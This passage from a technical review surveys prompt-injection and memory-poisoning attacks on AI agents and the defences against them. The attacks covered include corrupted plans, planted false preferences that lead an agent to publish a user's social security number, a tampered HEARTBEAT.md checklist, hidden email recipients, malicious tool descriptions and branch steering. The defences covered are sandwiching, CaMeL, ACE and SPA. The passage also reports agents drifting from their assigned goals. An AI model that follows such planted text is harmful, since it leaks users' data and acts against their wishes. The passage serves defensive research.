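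The request also gave the planner less to check against when the task asked for an opinion. Task-aligned injections changed the agent's answer on 94.7% of opinion questions, such as which technology product has been most influential, but on only 18.7% of factual ones. The crude injections worked on 70.7% of the opinion questions and none of the factual ones.

Patlan and colleagues then compared corrupting the plan with ordinary injection through web pages. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against both agents. The researchers added two defences: they marked retrieved content as data and put safety rules in the agents' instructions. With these defences, injection through web pages succeeded far less often against Agent-E, even when every retrieval contained planted text. Corrupting the first plan once still succeeded in 46% of cases, although the planner went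 back to the plan after every subtask.

This comparison favours the stored plan, because the defence marked web content as suspect but not the plan. It still shows that this kind of defence is limited, because planted text loses the label marking it as untrusted when it moves from a web page into the plan.

### Notes that return in later tasks

A plan usually lasts for one task, but stored notes can affect many. In the memory-poisoning part of AgentLAB, a memory system extracts apparent user preferences from material the agent reads, stores them as short statements and retrieves those that resemble a later request. Anyone who can email the user or edit a product description can therefore try to plant a false preference in memory.

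Jiang and colleagues limited each planted note to 15 words and had a model revise it until it looked like an ordinary preference. When the agent later receives a risky request that it should refuse, the notes give it a reason to comply. In their example, a user asks the agent to post every line of a text file publicly. The planted notes describe him as routinely automating such uploads, so the agent posts the whole file, including his social security number.

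The table compares these attacks with AgentLAB's task injection, where the planted text takes effect within the same task. It also gives results with a detector, a small model trained to find malicious instructions in tool outputs.

| Model | Task injection | With detector | Memory poisoning | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 30.9% |
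| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 12.7% | 63.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 13.8% | 67.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Claude resisted every task injection but did what the attacker wanted in 38.8% of the memory cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were also more vulnerable through memory than through task injection, while the other three models were less vulnerable through memory. Resistance to instructions in a tool output evidently doesn't carry over to notes that seem to record the user's wishes. The detector was much less useful against the notes, probably because a false preference doesn't look like an instruction.

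The two kinds of attack use different tasks, so the difference for any one model may not be due to memory alone. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5.1 refused the malicious tasks when acting as a monitor, but they don't report how often the other models refuse them without planted notes. Some of Claude's 38.8% could be requests it would have carried out anyway.

### A to-do list on a timer

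An agent with planted notes does nothing until a user gives it a task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built by Peter Steinberger, can also start work by itself. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes how it loads its stored files into the context at the start of each session, next to the user's prompt, and can rewrite those files as it works. One of them, HEARTBEAT.md, is a checklist for periodic background work. (Agents also write to-do lists to keep themselves on track within a task, which is a different use.)

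OpenClaw's heartbeat timer runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some login methods for Anthropic's models, according to the *Heartbeat* documentation page. The default prompt instructs the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists and adds "Follow it strictly." It also instructs the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. This restriction should prevent the agent from reviving stale tasks, but it also gives the file more influence over what the agent does next.

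OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only comments, and the software skips the heartbeat run if the file has no real content. The user can add tasks to the file or ask the agent to add them. The documentation also suggests a line for the heartbeat prompt that lets the agent replace the checklist when it becomes stale. This is a sensible way to keep a standing plan current. But the sample checklist begins with scanning the user's inboxes, so an agent set up this way could read strangers' emails and rewrite its standing instructions in the same run.

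Moltbook, a social network for AI assistants, used this file to get agents to visit regularly. Willison (2026) examined its installation instructions in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. A user joins by sending the agent a link to a "skill", a set of instructions that extends what the agent can do. The skill has the agent add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md. The entry directs the agent to download another file from Moltbook's website and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last check.

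The user's computer therefore stores only a pointer to the instructions, and whoever controls the website can change them. Willison warned that the owner might turn against the users, or that someone might break into the site. His post describes the mechanism but reports no such attack. The homepage listed 32,912 agents when he wrote it, and a changed file could have reached many of them within hours. Checking HEARTBEAT.md for tampering wouldn't have revealed the change, because the entry there would have stayed the same.

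The heartbeat can also spread text without changing the checklist. By default, it runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background enters the context for later requests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), using a private copy of Moltbook and false posts that contained no explicit malicious instructions. In the worst conditions, the posts misled the agent within a session in 61% of cases, the agent saved the false content to long-term memory in 91%, and the content influenced its behaviour in a later session in 76%.

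Those figures are maximums from a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers later proposed removing heartbeat runs from the session record when there is nothing to report, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared context remains a risk. OpenClaw also has a setting that runs each heartbeat in a fresh session, without the conversation history. The agent still reads HEARTBEAT.md, so an entry planted there would survive.

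### Clean and corrupted sources for a new plan

When an agent stores plans and notes, its plan at step $t$ depends on the goal $g$, the stored text $m$, and the tool outputs $o_1, \ldots, o_t$, so $p_t = F(g, m, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$. Starting a new session clears the tool outputs but not $m$. If $m$ contains an attacker's step, the agent can include that step in every new plan, even if it works out each plan carefully.

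In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting each trial into two OpenClaw sessions. In the first, the agent did a legitimate task and came across planted content in an email, a chat, a forum or a marketplace listing. The content was disguised as a useful update, such as a rule that outgoing messages should also go to another address. The second session began with the files left by the first but no conversation history, and the attacker did nothing further.

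With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 53% to 100% of trials, depending on the scenario and on whether the agent read the content at the user's request or on a schedule. Each combination had only 15 trials, but across four models the attack succeeded in 372 of 480. When the planted rule added a recipient, the agent still completed the user's task in every successful attack, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

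A smaller experiment by the same group comes closer to comparing clean and corrupted sources. Ma and colleagues planted a harmless writing convention in the agent's memory that called for a short risk review in each document. The agent included a review in 14 of 30 tasks, but in none when the convention was absent or the user's instructions overrode it. When memory also held a general rule against unrequested additions, the agent included a review in 4 of 30 tasks.

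A clear instruction from the user can override a stored note, but the user has to know what to rule out. Few people who ask for an email would think to forbid hidden recipients. Agent-E had similar trouble with chained steps, since a request for a recipe doesn't explicitly forbid looking up an address. An agent that compares an old plan with the goal can leave a plausible planted step in place. Discarding the plan and writing a new one from the goal alone would remove that step, as long as the agent didn't read the planted text again. None of these studies tested this directly.

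Restoring an earlier copy of the store can give the agent a clean source again. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates an attack that adds a fabricated rule to the agent's memory, and it proposes recovery from checkpoints as a remedy. This works only if the checkpoint was saved before the rule was planted, and the agent loses anything useful it has learned since then.

Ma and colleagues propose storing outside claims without letting the agent plan from them. Their system, ZoneClaw, puts these claims in a low-trust part of memory that neither the planner nor the component that acts can read. A third component moves a claim into trusted memory only if it agrees with the user's policy or with trusted information already there. With ZoneClaw, attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. The prototype relies on separate contexts and limits on tools, and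 the operating system does not enforce the separation.

This kind of protection might block legitimate updates, such as the billing provider's change of endpoint. The new endpoint is an outside claim, and the billing agent's trusted memory contains only the old one. If the gatekeeper rejects the new endpoint, the plan stays out of date. If the user has approved the provider's documentation as an official source, the agent can recover, but anyone who can edit that documentation may also be able to get text into trusted memory.

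Whether frequent replanning helps or harms also depends on what the agent bases each new plan on. An agent that runs every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. If a planted entry in its checklist had an independent 1% chance of taking effect in each run, it would have about a 38% chance of taking effect at least once within a day. If the agent instead rebuilt the checklist from the user's own words before each run, without reading the old version, a planted entry would last at most 30 minutes.

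## Repeating the user's goal before every step

The software that runs an agent can save the user's request when the task begins and insert a word-for-word copy into the context after every tool output. The agent can then base each new plan on the original request, with no restriction on what it reads. Developers call this prompt sandwiching, because the untrusted text ends up between two copies of the request. It is the simplest kind of protected goal statement. Ordinary code makes the copies, so nothing on a web page can change their wording.

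Sandwiching puts a copy of the goal $g$ after each tool output, so the formula for an agent that replans at every step becomes

$$p_t = F(g, o_1, g, o_2, g, \ldots, o_t, g).$$

The billing agent would read the documentation page, including the planted export instruction, and then reread the user's request for last week's sales and a chart just before choosing its next step.

Repeating the goal should help most in long tasks, where many pages of tool output separate the original request from the latest decision. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a post about building the general-purpose agent Manus, Ji (2025) writes that a typical task takes about 50 tool calls and warns that the agent can forget earlier goals over such a long loop. The repetition may also help because the model then reads the user's actual goal after any planted text that poses as the user's latest instruction.

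Repeating the user's goal does not remove tool outputs from what the agent reads when it plans. Unlike an agent with a fixed plan, it rereads any injected text at every step, and only the model's training inclines it to prefer the user's words. An attacker who expects the repetition can also tailor the injection to it, for example by presenting the planted step as something the user's request requires.

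*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, includes a variant that refers to the request instead of repeating it. The software puts the request in brackets at the start and, after each tool output, tells the agent to follow only the bracketed instruction and ignore any in the output. This reminder is short, but the request may be far back in the context. Taken literally, the reminder would also forbid the billing agent from following the provider's instruction to use the new address.

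### The repeated prompt in AgentLAB

Jiang and colleagues tested a defence they call "repeated prompt" against AgentLAB's many-turn attacks. The defence repeats the user's prompt at each round of interaction. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Objective drifting | With repeated prompt | Task injection | With repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
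| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 86.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 79.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 43.1% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Repeating the user's goal made objective drifting less successful on every model, and on GPT-5.1 its success rate fell by more than half. The success rate of task injection fell by 11 to 19 percentage points on Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini, but it hardly changed on GPT-5.1 and rose slightly on Qwen. Repeating the goal prevented a larger share of the drift than of the task injections on all five models vulnerable to both attacks, although the gap on Gemini was small (35% against 26%).

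A likely reason is that only the shopping attack contradicts the user's request, though the experiment doesn't establish this. In the shopping tests, the user wants a low price and the planted text promotes quality or a brand, so restating the request puts the conflicting goals side by side. In task injection, repeating a request for a calendar entry doesn't contradict the planted claim that the agent must first search the mailbox. An agent that believes the claim can reread the request and still do the search. If so, the falls on Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini would come from cases in which the agent had been distracted from its task more than persuaded that the extra step was part of it.

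The memory-poisoning results fit this explanation less well. Attacks became less successful on every model, even though the risky request comes from the user and repeating it might be expected to add to the pressure to comply. The success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.1% on Claude and from 51.3% to 27.0% on GPT-5.1, but only from 63.3% to 56.8% on GPT-4o. Perhaps a fresh copy of the request leads the model to judge it on its own merits instead of through the notes.

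Every task-injection rate in the table matches a whole number of cases out of 144, which may be the total. If so, the change on GPT-5.1 is a single case and the rise on Qwen is three, so neither shows that repetition made any difference. The drift rates with the repeated prompt all match whole numbers out of 29, but none of the undefended drift rates do, which suggests that the two sets of runs covered different cases. With samples this small, the falls in drift on Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but the falls on the other four models are probably too large for that.

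### What sandwiching costs when nobody attacks

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, measured how sandwiching affects both attacks and an agent's ordinary work. They tested two open models, Gemma 4 12B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, using attack texts that don't adapt to the model. They used the injection-attack benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent, as well as two benchmarks without attacks, BFCL for tool use over a conversation and WorkBench for office tasks.

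| Measure | Gemma | Gemma, sandwiched | Nemotron | Nemotron, sandwiched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 39.5% | 34.1% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| InjecAgent (base), attack success | 1.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 84.5% | 83.5% | 48.5% | 44.3% |
| BFCL score | 57.0 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 19.0 |
| WorkBench score | 55.9 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 |

Sandwiching prevented most of the InjecAgent attacks on Nemotron and about half of those in AgentDojo. On Gemma, it barely lowered the attack success rate in AgentDojo, and the rate rose slightly on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, from 53.4% to 56.1%. Dhouib and colleagues' training method reduced Gemma's attack success rate in AgentDojo to 1.0%, with the same 83.5% utility as sandwiching.

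The losses on BFCL are surprisingly large for a defence that only repeats what the user wanted, possibly because the model takes each copy for a new request and redoes work it has already done. In a conversation, the user may also change or extend the task, so the software has to decide which message still states the goal. Repeating an old message would tie the agent to an outdated goal, much as a fixed plan does.

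### Goal drift without an attacker

An agent can also drift from its goal during a long task when nobody has injected any content. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent manages the portfolio quarter by quarter, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals require different stocks, so the agent's purchases show which one it is pursuing.

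Their main drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no competing pressure. The score is $\max(0, \phi_b - \phi_e)$, where $\phi_b$ and $\phi_e$ are the shares of the available budget invested in goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and test runs. An agent that invests 80% in these stocks at baseline and 60% under test scores 0.2. A second score measures inaction, meaning a failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

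In one setting, the researchers pressured the agent with news articles and with stakeholder emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to change. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. When the prompt also called this the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the competing one, all four models drifted significantly less. The wording of a goal therefore matters, and repeating a short or vague request may help little.

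Another setting had no such messages. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profits temporarily, as a means to its emissions goal, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Here the forceful wording wasn't enough to prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell the wrong ones. For the other models, too, failing to sell was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

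Arike and colleagues then tested what causes the drift, and their results weaken the case for recency. They replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, even though the system prompt was just as far away. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such examples. They concluded that agents drift mainly by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Neither test is conclusive, because repeated filler is easier to ignore than real tool outputs, and an agent that copied the meaningless sentences couldn't trade at all. It therefore scored high on drift without having adopted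 a different goal.

If an agent keeps replanning, copying would make its past steps compete with the user's request. Ji noticed something similar in Manus. When it reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it tends to repeat earlier actions because they fill its context.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders, again with no attacker. They had three open models play customers in simulated retail and airline conversations, and restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the gap between a model's word-by-word predictions and those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation. The reminders reduced this gap by 6% to 12% on average and raised another model's ratings of the replies by 16% to 27%.

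They describe the size of the gap, $D_t$, with the equation

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + h(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $h$ is the systematic pull on the model, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. In their tests, drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders usually lowered the level. In some conversations it resumed after the reminder, which favours restating the goal at every step over doing so occasionally. The estimates vary by model, however. The level at which drift settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

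Newer models drift much less in the original setting. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with profit as the goal and a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a hospital triage simulation, nearly all the models recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

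A reminder can't easily fix some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning typically seemed to recognise the correct goal after taking over but struggled to pursue it. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen and the standard version of Claude carried on as before, even though the prompt now contained only the new goal. Putting the correct goal in the context evidently doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes drift as hard to detect and correct while an agent is working, because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

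### The user's words and the agent's own list

Manus also kept its goals near the end of the context, but the agent wrote the reminder itself. Ji says that on complex tasks the agent creates a file called todo.md and rewrites it as it works, checking off finished steps. Each rewrite puts the overall plan at the end of the context, where the model is more likely to attend to it. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025) notes that Manus has developed its agent software further since the original post, so current versions may work differently.

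The two kinds of reminder occupy the same place in the context but come from different sources. The software's copy is always $g$. The agent's list at step $t$ is

$$\ell_t = R(g, \ell_{t-1}, o_1, \ldots, o_t),$$

where $R$ is the model's rewriting of the list. Injected text can enter the list through any of the tool outputs, and from then on the previous list carries it forward. If the billing agent accepts the planted export as part of the migration, it may write "export customer list" between "find new endpoint" and "draw chart". Each rewrite then repeats the attacker's step, in the agent's own words, at the most prominent point in the context. The habit that protects the agent from forgetting its task would also protect the planted step from being forgotten.

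Ji's post is about keeping an agent on topic and reports no tests with attacks. The closest evidence comes from Agent-E, which often followed well-disguised steps planted in its stored plan even though its planner also saw the user's request. None of these studies compared a verbatim user request with a list written by the agent under the same attack.

Unlike the user's request, the list records progress. After 30 tool calls, the billing agent can't tell from the original request that it has already found the new endpoint. A designer can keep both by having the software add the request below the agent's latest list, so that the agent reads the goal right after the list that should serve it. The task-injection results suggest that this would help the agent notice an item that plainly conflicts with the request more reliably than one that seems to help with it.

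Even an exact copy of the user's goal protects only what the user wrote. If the user asks the agent to "follow the steps in the provider's migration guide," the guide's author can influence the plan, and after every tool output the software repeats the instruction to follow the guide.

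## Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content

If the agent only repeats the user's goal, the planner still reads injected text, and the defense relies on the model to follow the user's words instead. In a stricter approach, the agent writes a fixed plan, $p = F(g)$, from the user's goal $g$ alone, before it reads any untrusted content.

### One model to plan and another to read

The approach grew out of *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the two.

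Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text in a variable, VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model refers to the email only by its variable name, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that could act on it.

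Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it on. The controller must never pass on free text, because it could contain another injection.

In this first version, the privileged model could still choose its steps one at a time, as a ReAct agent does, as long as it saw only variable names. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and warned that a single bug that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text that someone has tricked them into pasting.

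### Committing to the steps in advance

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Two of the designs fix the plan. In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. In code-then-execute, it writes a program, which can call a quarantined model as well as tools.

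In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that writes an email to John's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but can rewrite the whole body of the email, because the model composes it after reading the calendar.

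How much usefulness the agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can't use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. These are judgements from case studies, and the paper doesn't measure the loss.

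The protection also depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if a file assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command, an injection could still have it use those commands to find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

The formula $p = F(g)$ hides this problem because it describes only the plan. To carry out the plan, the agent also needs values for each action, and a plan with branches needs something to decide between them. The planner usually reads descriptions of the available tools as well. Let $d$ be those descriptions and $o_{<i}$ the tool outputs before step $i$. The plan and the action at step $i$ are then

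$$p = F(g, d), \qquad a_i = p_i\big(c_i(o_{<i}),\ x_i(o_{<i})\big),$$

where $c_i$ stands for the conditions that select a branch and $x_i$ for the values passed to the tool. Tool outputs can't change $p$, so every action the agent takes is one that the planner wrote before reading them. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Tool outputs can still change $x_i$ and $c_i$, and whoever writes a tool's description can change $d$.

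### CaMeL and the values passed into a plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses the values used in the plan's steps. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the weakness that the CaMeL paper found in his own design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted text there, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which handles the address only by its variable name, then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

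CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives only the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step.

| Step in the program | Origin of the value | Rule before the step runs |
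|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | An outsider may have written it | Always allowed |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | Derived from the email, so equally suspect | The answer must have the form of an email address |
| Send the reminder to that address | Subject and message come from the program, the recipient from the email | Allowed only if the recipient is trusted |

Planted text in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists and the quarantined model has no tools. At worst, it can produce a wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it checks the policy before sending anything. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, the system sends the reminder. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve it.

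These tags, called capabilities, record a value's source and who may read it. In this example, the policy checks only the recipient. If the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a summary of the email, planted text could have falsified the summary, and the policy would still have allowed the assistant to send it.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues claim CaMeL "effectively solves", is a favourable test for a fixed plan. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of its 97 tasks need the agent to revise its plan or policy. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which can't be planned in advance. AgentDojo's attack texts also don't adapt to the defence. This matters less than usual for CaMeL's guarantee about the order of actions, because no wording can change a program that the model has already written. It matters more for the values used in those actions, because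 an attacker could search for values that the policy permits.

Willison welcomed CaMeL because its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks. In his view, a detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the other 1%. But Debenedetti and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain security policies, and frequent approval requests may train them to approve everything.

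Writing a good policy is also harder than it looks. CaMeL's rule for the AgentDojo payment tool roughly requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. Xiang and colleagues argue that this rule is both too strict and too lenient. It blocks the agent from paying a bill that arrived by email, even when the user asks it to, because the recipient's details come from the email. It would also allow the inflated flower payment described earlier, because it ignores where the amount comes from.

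### ACE and malicious tool descriptions

A planner needs information about a tool to call it, so developers usually provide each tool's name, description and list of inputs. If a third party supplies the tool, that party also writes the description, which the planner reads before making the plan.

Li, Mallick and colleagues showed how to exploit this when they presented their system, *ACE*, at a security conference in February 2026. They attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app separately but lets its planner read all the app descriptions. In their example, a user wants to know the fare between two streets, and two installed apps can calculate it. The description of the malicious app, QuickRide, includes an instruction to leave its competitor, MetroHail, out of the plan. The planner follows the instruction, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare.

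ACE prevents this by having its planner work without knowing which apps the user has installed. It proceeds in three stages:

1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request. It invents the tools it would need, giving each one a description and a type for its inputs and outputs, and writes a program that uses them. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.
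2. A concrete planner matches the invented tools with installed apps. It judges each pair separately, asking only whether this app can do this job, so one app's description can't affect the decision about another app. The system then checks the completed plan against rules on where private data may go.
3. An executor runs the program, with each app in its own container and with access only to the data it needs.

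The types also limit what an app can return. ACE required a number for the fare, so when QuickRide returned instructions to misreport MetroHail's fare, ACE reported an error for QuickRide and showed MetroHail's real fare. This check only covers the form of the answer, so QuickRide could still have returned a false number for its own fare.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, and it never called the attacker's app, whichever model they used. It picked the right app for the user's task in about 84% of cases with GPT-4o and about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. These figures measure only whether the agent used the expected app, since the benchmark's simulated apps don't return realistic answers. On a set of tool-use tasks from LangChain that do check the final result, ACE completed 80% to 100% of tasks with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o and o3-mini together,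 it completed only 66.7% of the hardest set, questions about a small database.

On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as failures, because the app's description fitted the task and the planted text didn't affect the choice. That is reasonable for measuring injection, but it means a malicious app with a plausible description can still get into the plan. ACE stops such an app from changing the other steps, and the data rules limit what it can receive.

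ACE handles one request at a time and doesn't yet support groups of related apps. Li and colleagues say they can't formally prove that its privacy checks are sound because its programs run in Python, whose behaviour is too complex to model fully.

### SPA and values saved for later requests

A plan made from the request alone works well unless the request depends on an earlier task, as in "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent gives the stored invoice to the planner, it also gives the planner anything an attacker wrote in it.

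When *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) saves the result of a step, it stores the contents, a security label and a short description separately. The planner wrote the description when it planned the step, before the tool had returned anything, so the invoice's author could not influence it. The next day's planner reads this description and writes a step to retrieve the invoice. The contents appear only when the program runs, with their original label attached.

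SPA checks the labels on the whole plan before it runs any tool. Each label has two parts, confidentiality $C$ and integrity $I$, which here means trustworthiness. SPA lets information flow from a source $s$ to a destination $d$ only if

$$C(s) \sqsubseteq C(d) \quad \text{and} \quad I(d) \sqsubseteq I(s).$$

The destination must have clearance for the information, and the information must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value derived from several others is as confidential as the most sensitive of them and only as trustworthy as the least trusted. For example, the quarantined model's summary of a stranger's email is no more trustworthy than the email itself.

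Suppose the invoice contains an attacker's account number. The number has a low integrity label and the payment tool requires a high one, so SPA rejects the plan. But SPA would also reject a plan to pay a genuine invoice, because the label records only where the number came from and SPA cannot check whether it is correct.

Girrens and Wang measured this drawback on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each of the 97 tasks into several successive requests. All runs used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. In half of the configurations, SPA invented its tools from the request, as ACE does, and then matched them to real ones.

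| Configuration | Utility, one request | Attack success | Utility, several requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool descriptions | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Real tool descriptions, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Invented tools | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools, with label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Without label checks, fixing the plan stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks on single requests. Those four were all on the same banking task. Adding the checks stopped them too but cut utility by almost half, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. The checks could still be useful against the attacks on values that they are meant to stop, which AgentDojo barely tests. Its planted texts mainly try to make the agent take extra actions, and a fixed plan already prevents those.

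The main results don't include an ordinary agent on the same model, so they don't show how much the fixed plan alone reduces utility. The 0.2% for several requests probably overstates the remaining risk, because it corresponds to about two runs, and Girrens and Wang mention two that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

Planning with invented tools worked far less well here than in Li and colleagues' tests. About three quarters of these runs failed because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one. The smaller model may be partly responsible. ACE's planner also received a trusted description of the environment along with the request on the LangChain tasks. Without such a description, a planner has to guess what kinds of tools exist. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that when SPA's planner reads the real tool descriptions instead, a malicious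 one may influence the plan.

Hiding the contents of stored items from the planner interfered little with their reuse. When an earlier request had saved the item that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Showing the planner the contents raised utility from 62.5% to 65.9% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang warn that this is a weak test of delayed attacks, because the planted texts weren't written to take effect in a later request. Ma and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw were written to do that, and they succeeded in most trials.

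SPA also does not replan. If a plan fails a check or a tool returns an error, the request ends there, and the planner receives no explanation. Girrens and Wang chose this because a planner that could keep revising a rejected plan might eventually produce a harmful version that passes. Under SPA, the billing agent would call the retired endpoint, receive the error and stop.

### Steering the agent between branches

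Branches help a fixed plan handle unexpected situations, but Xiang and colleagues warned that an attacker who controls a branch's condition can steer the agent.

Branches are relatively rare when an agent works through well-defined tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 3.7 branches and 4.9 tool calls. The paper also adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner can't see the screen, its programs have to handle cookie banners, failed clicks and many other possibilities. They average 39.7 branches and 41.1 tool calls, and about half of their steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

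Before each action, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, then checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible. The result determines which branch runs next. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Smaller open models performed up to 19% better, presumably because they had a stronger model's plan to follow.

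Foerster and colleagues also showed how to attack this design without injecting a new action or making the agent leave its program, a method they call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program contains a routine for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels make the vision model output the wrong location for a button.

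They tried two cross-checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model to confirm the first one's answer. They designed attacks to show the limits of each. A fake banner can appear in the page's code as well as on the screen, and altered pixels can make the first model give an answer that the second finds plausible. They concluded that any defence of this kind for computer-use agents would be probabilistic. CaMeL's policies can distinguish sending an email from reading one, but the same click action may open a tab or confirm a bank transfer.

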